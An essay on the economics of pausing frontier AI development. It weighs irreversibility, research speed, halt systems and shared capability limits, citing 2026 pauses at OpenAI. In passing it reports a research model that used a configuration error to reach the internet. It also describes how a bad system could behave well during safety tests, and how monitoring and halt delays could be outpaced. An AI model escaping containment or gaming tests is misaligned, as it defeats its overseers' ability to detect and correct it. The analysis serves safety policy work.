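Now suppose the company can wait. Waiting lowers its payoff by 1 and has probability q of revealing whether the system would be good or bad. If the company finds out, it builds the system only if it would be good, so its average payoff is 7, or 6 after subtracting 1 for the wait. If it doesn't find out, it builds anyway with the original odds, and its average payoff is 1, or 0 after the same subtraction. Waiting is therefore worth 6q on average.

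| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now, with no way back | 1 |
| Build now, with a way to undo a bad result | 6.4 |
| Wait, with q = 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Wait, with q = 1/6 | 1 |
| Wait, with q = 0.5 | 3 |
| Wait, with q = 1 | 6 |

In this example, waiting beats building irreversibly only if q is above 1/6. Waiting never beats building reversibly, even if it is certain to reveal the truth, because waiting every time loses more value than fixing an occasional mistake.

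Irreversibility alone is no reason to pause, because waiting has no value with perfect foresight. A company that already knew its system was good would build it today and gain 10 rather than the 9 it would get by waiting. If it knew the system was bad, it wouldn't build it now or later.

The same formula covers an imperfect safety test. Suppose the wait produces a test that passes every good system and catches a bad one with probability q, and the company builds whatever passes. Waiting is again worth 6q, so the test only has to catch more than one bad system in six to justify the wait. But q might be close to zero if a bad system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and the company would see only good results.

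If the catastrophe is worth −100 instead of −20, building now has an expected value of −23, so a company that knows nothing more shouldn't build. Waiting is then worth 7q − 1, which beats never building if q is above 1/7, almost the same threshold as before. But if the wait teaches nothing, the company should now stay stopped, whereas in the original example it should go ahead. People who agree on a pause may therefore still disagree about how it should end.

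### How speed weakens the case for waiting

Speed affects q, though it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose safety researchers have a 3 per cent chance each month of finding out whether the system is safe. Over a year, q is about 31 per cent and waiting is worth 1.8.

Then suppose AI progress becomes four times faster while the researchers work at their old pace. A three-month delay now gives up as much progress as a year's delay did before, so it might also subtract 1 from the expected value. In three months, the researchers' chance of success, q, is only 9 per cent. Waiting that long has an expected value of 0.5, which is less than that of building now. A full year's pause would restore q to 31 per cent, but it would subtract 4, leaving an expected value of −1.2. The pause is no longer worthwhile, even though the bad result is no more likely or permanent than before.

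This depends on the researchers failing to keep up. If AI made them four times faster too, their chance would return to 31 per cent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the acceleration will be uneven. AI should speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which needs slow experiments, and people and their institutions are especially hard to speed up.

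MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the decision would have been quite different and much riskier. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

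Research on AI already has a version of this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even with enough time, evaluators may lack tests hard enough to be informative. Ord adds that self-improving AI could make each new model a larger jump from the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

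### What OpenAI's pauses could teach

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the earlier pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks the company suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to tighten security in its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, and carried out smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

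The later pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It then barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

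Eleven days is a reasonable time to find and fix a configuration error, but far too short to learn how the aims of a much more capable model might differ from those of today's models. So q may have been high for whether the test environment had a hole, but it was probably very low for whether the next model would try to get out. The smaller runs in August were better suited to the second question, although they could reveal little about problems that appear only at full scale.

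Both pauses briefly reduced speed, and the security work made later mistakes easier to contain. If a model misbehaves on an isolated computer, its developers can usually undo the damage. The pauses did much less to make the models' behaviour predictable.

During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers use OpenAI's leading models through the company's own servers, so OpenAI could withdraw a bad model after release, though it couldn't undo the harm already done. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't retrieve the copies. Waiting before release is therefore worth more when the weights will be public.

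### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A training job also stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

This kind of measure could be very valuable because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. Suppose a halt system has a probability h of turning an irreversible bad result into one that people can undo for a loss of 2. Building now is then worth 1 + 5.4h. If h is 0.5, building now is worth 3.7, while a wait with an even chance of revealing the truth is worth 3.

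But h depends mostly on things other than the 35 seconds, which start only when somebody gives the order. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity, then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process could take an hour. Agent-4, the model in *AI 2027* that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, would do about half an hour of human thinking in 35 seconds and 50 hours in an hour. Automatic stops avoid the delay, but only for behaviour that somebody has listed beforehand.

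A halt also can't recall an email, make a stolen password secret again or delete a copy on somebody else's server. It makes harm easier to reverse while it is still inside the company's computers. A halt works only if people notice the problem and are willing to act, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* they aren't willing.

### Limits that companies would share

If one company pauses, the rest of the industry can continue. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Later that week, Altman's idea of a joint pause with rivals became public. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might be hard to persuade.

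On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

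This amounts to a series of pauses that end when the evidence is good enough, not on a fixed date. If the evidence never arrives, the company stays where it is. In the original worked decision, that rule is worth 7q − 1, which is worse than the 6q from waiting and then going ahead anyway. If the bad result is worth −100 instead, the rule is the right choice. So the proposal makes most sense to people who think the catastrophe would do far more harm than the benefits would do good. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would similarly require documented evidence of safety before each frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. It acknowledges that making this evidence as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

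Agreed limits would reduce speed and, if companies set them low enough, keep AI at a level where people could still correct mistakes. To set them low enough, companies would need to know roughly where the point of no return is, and nobody does. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they don't mention government involvement either, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

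### What to measure

A limit needs a unit, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan praises loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't measure what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show how large those gains can be. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own.

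| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss could fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

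Kaplan also objects that companies could shift their figures by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Companies also measure loss on their own internal code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters particularly for the value of waiting, because a model that has it may also defeat the tests that a pause is supposed to produce.

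Ord's simpler proposal is to make leading companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A regulator could compare these times with how long its own work takes. If a safety review lasts three months and a generation lasts a year, the review finishes nine months before the next model. If a generation lasts one month, the company has built three successors by the time the review is done. The report would show that the review had become too slow to be useful, but it wouldn't slow the company down or make its mistakes easier to reverse.

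Ord also lists restrictions that would reduce speed directly, such as a monthly cap on capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, or a ban on some approaches to self-improvement. Reliable measurement would help enforce any of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public figures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Ord's figure, generation time, is not among them.

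However, more openness might itself speed up AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that confidential information might help other developers go faster. This reason may be true, though it also serves the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. Letting a trusted outsider see the evidence and publish only a conclusion avoids some of the problem, but the public must then take that conclusion largely on trust.

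### What can wait for better AI

People could also postpone work on some problems until they have aligned superintelligence to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a well-aligned superintelligence could solve some problems, but they criticise the view that it would solve all the others and so alignment is the only challenge worth preparing for. A problem can wait if it won't become urgent before the help arrives and if the good solutions will still be available then. An open question in mathematics meets both conditions.

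Other problems arrive too early. AI might help somebody design a biological weapon before anyone has built a superintelligence that could defend against it. In other cases, the problem comes later but the chance to solve it disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for this:

- Early decisions set precedents. The rules for the first claims to resources in space, or for the first digital minds with a plausible claim to rights, may shape all the later ones.
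- Some solutions take years, such as reforming a slow institution or spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.
- People may agree to share power only while they don't know who will have it.

Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. Both might sign a treaty to share the benefits, since either could lose. Once one of them has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it has much less reason to sign. This reverses the lesson from Arrow and Fisher, because new knowledge destroys the option of a treaty instead of making it more useful. A pause would help here only if the countries negotiated while they were still uncertain who would win.

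Institutional delays can be just as important. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. That delay was harmful in a pandemic, and it would matter more if AI made research ten times faster. Officials would need to change the notice rule beforehand, because that takes time too.

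MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest getting superintelligent help sooner, improving it and deciding who has access to it. This complicates the case for slowing AI, because a pause on every kind of AI would also delay tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research. A pause on only the most capable new models would still let people use the existing ones.

### The case against delay

Delaying AI also delays its benefits, even if nobody misuses the time. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave two main reasons for building superintelligence, one of which was the prospect of a much better world. Altman and Brockman still think it is imperative to build smarter AI, and mention that AI already helps people find treatments for diseases.

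Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million deaths that could have been prevented. These losses are as irreversible as anything critics of AI fear, so a pause doesn't keep every option open. But about 8 billion people are alive now, so if a year's delay lowered the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, not counting future generations. If people learned nothing during the delay, it would save nobody. The comparison depends on q again, and people who disagree about the value of a pause may simply disagree about how much researchers would learn.

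Rivals might also continue. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Suppose q is 0.5, so that waiting is worth 3 if everyone else waits too. If a rival instead builds a system with the same odds as one built now, the result is worth 1, or 0 after subtracting 1 for the delay. Waiting is still better than building now if the chance that a rival does this is below two thirds. But if the rival is careless and its system is as likely to be bad as good, the result is worth −6 after the same subtraction, and waiting is better only if the chance is below 22 per cent.

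These figures are a good argument for agreements between companies, since an agreement that rivals keep makes waiting more valuable. They are a weaker argument against a company pausing alone, because they rest on the assumption that rivals' behaviour is fixed. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer, Faisal reports. OpenAI's example may not have influenced that decision, but rivals clearly don't always race ahead.

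A pause can also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training but keep buying chips, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than any before it. If computing power doubles every year, companies would have eight times as much after a three-year pause. That jump might make lessons from earlier models less useful, which would work against the purpose of the pause. Computing power would grow by only 2 per cent during an 11-day pause, so this objection applies mainly to long pauses that don't restrict chip purchases.

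Finally, a temporary restriction may never end. Officials who enforce it acquire budgets and powers, established companies may like rules that keep newcomers out, and nobody can prove that a technology is perfectly safe. In the worked decision, suppose q is 0.5 and a pause that becomes permanent is worth −1, because the world bears the loss from waiting and gets nothing in return. If the chance that the pause becomes permanent is above one half, building now is better. For someone who values the bad result at −100, pausing is still better, because even a permanent ban is better than building without knowing more.

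Some temporary measures become permanent, and others are relaxed as people learn more. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax still formally expires every year, but Parliament always renews it, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard when the government depends on the restriction or the revenue. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and replaced the halt with safety rules, which the US authorities relaxed within a few years as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. The biologists could learn a great deal from small, contained experiments, and the technology they were studying was not speeding up research on itself.
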